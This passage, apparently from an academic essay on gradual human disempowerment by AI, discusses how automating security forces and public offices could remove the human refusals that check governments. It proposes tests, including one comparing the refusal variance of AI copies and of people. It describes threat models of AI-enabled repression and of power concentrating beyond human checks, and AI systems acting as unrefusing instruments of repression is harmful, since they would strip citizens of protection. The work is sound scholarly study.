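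Jedlička expects people whose income comes from AI companies and their suppliers to defend the technology, and people who have lost work or independence to oppose it. Outcomes would also differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because they regulate AI and protect workers in different ways. The expectation of powerful AI might provoke a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrived. Such an upheaval could stop the development of AI, but he accepts that governments might also suppress the unrest and emerge stronger.

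Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer, as Jedlička acknowledges, because they expect AI-equipped security forces to keep a revolution under control. The human-staffing claim makes that answer more specific. The British government used about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, any of whom could in principle have refused. If machines had made up most of that force, refusals by the remaining soldiers might not have mattered. Resistance is therefore most likely to work before a government automates its security forces, so the order in which institutions automate is crucial. If offices and factories automate long before armies do, people will lose their jobs while soldiers can still refuse to act against them.

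Neither the thesis nor Jedlička predicts that order. He says his framework is not a complete predictive model, and a theory that allows for backlash, repression and calm acceptance is hard to refute. But his emphasis on differences between countries is useful, because researchers can compare countries that automate at different speeds. They could not do this if disempowerment were as uniform and global as the scenarios suggest.

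### Three tests

The human-staffing claim needs tests in which the older theories would predict a different result. One such test would compare public offices that have the same source of revenue but automate at different times. Rentier-state theory gives no reason for their conduct to differ. Suppose the offices that automate used to correct 50 of every 100 wrongful demands before a court became involved, and now correct 35. Over the same period, offices that keep their staff go from 60 to 58. The estimated effect of removing staff is then a fall of 13 corrections per 100 wrongful demands, which is the automated offices' fall of 15 minus the other offices' fall of 2. This estimate holds even if governments automate their worst offices first, as long as both groups' correction rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

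Lipsky's readers would also expect a decline, because software that applies fixed rules removes officials' discretion. To separate the two explanations, a government could add a third group of offices, in which AI systems have as much discretion as the human officials. These offices should do about as well as the offices staffed by people if discretion is what matters, and worse if it matters that officials belong to the public they serve. Neither result would show whether ministers as a whole need the public less, because every office in the study would belong to a government that still had plenty of human staff.

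Researchers could run a second test in a laboratory now, giving human officials and copies of an AI system the same series of doubtful orders, with different case files, and counting how many refuse each order. Suppose both groups refuse 10% of the time on average. If 100 people decide independently, the number of refusals should typically vary by about 3 from one order to the next. If 100 copies always decide alike, it will vary by about 30. If AI staff lack separate minds, as claimed, the copies' result should be much nearer to 30. If their refusals varied about as little as people's, part of the case for a missing mechanism would disappear.

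The third test uses historical cases in which rulers hired foreign police and soldiers, who do not belong to the population they control but still need wages and can refuse orders. If belonging to the population restrains security forces, foreign units should be more willing than local ones to use force against protesters, even in countries with similar oil income. In 2011, Bahrain's police, many of them recruited abroad, helped to suppress an uprising, while Egypt's largely conscript army let its president fall. The comparison proves little, since Bahrain also had sectarian divisions and military help from Saudi Arabia. Paine's theory gives another explanation, because foreign officers can expect to lose their jobs under a new government. Researchers would have to compare foreign units with local ones that had just as much to lose. If the two behaved alike, removing local people from the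 security forces would matter less than the argument about implicit alignment implies.
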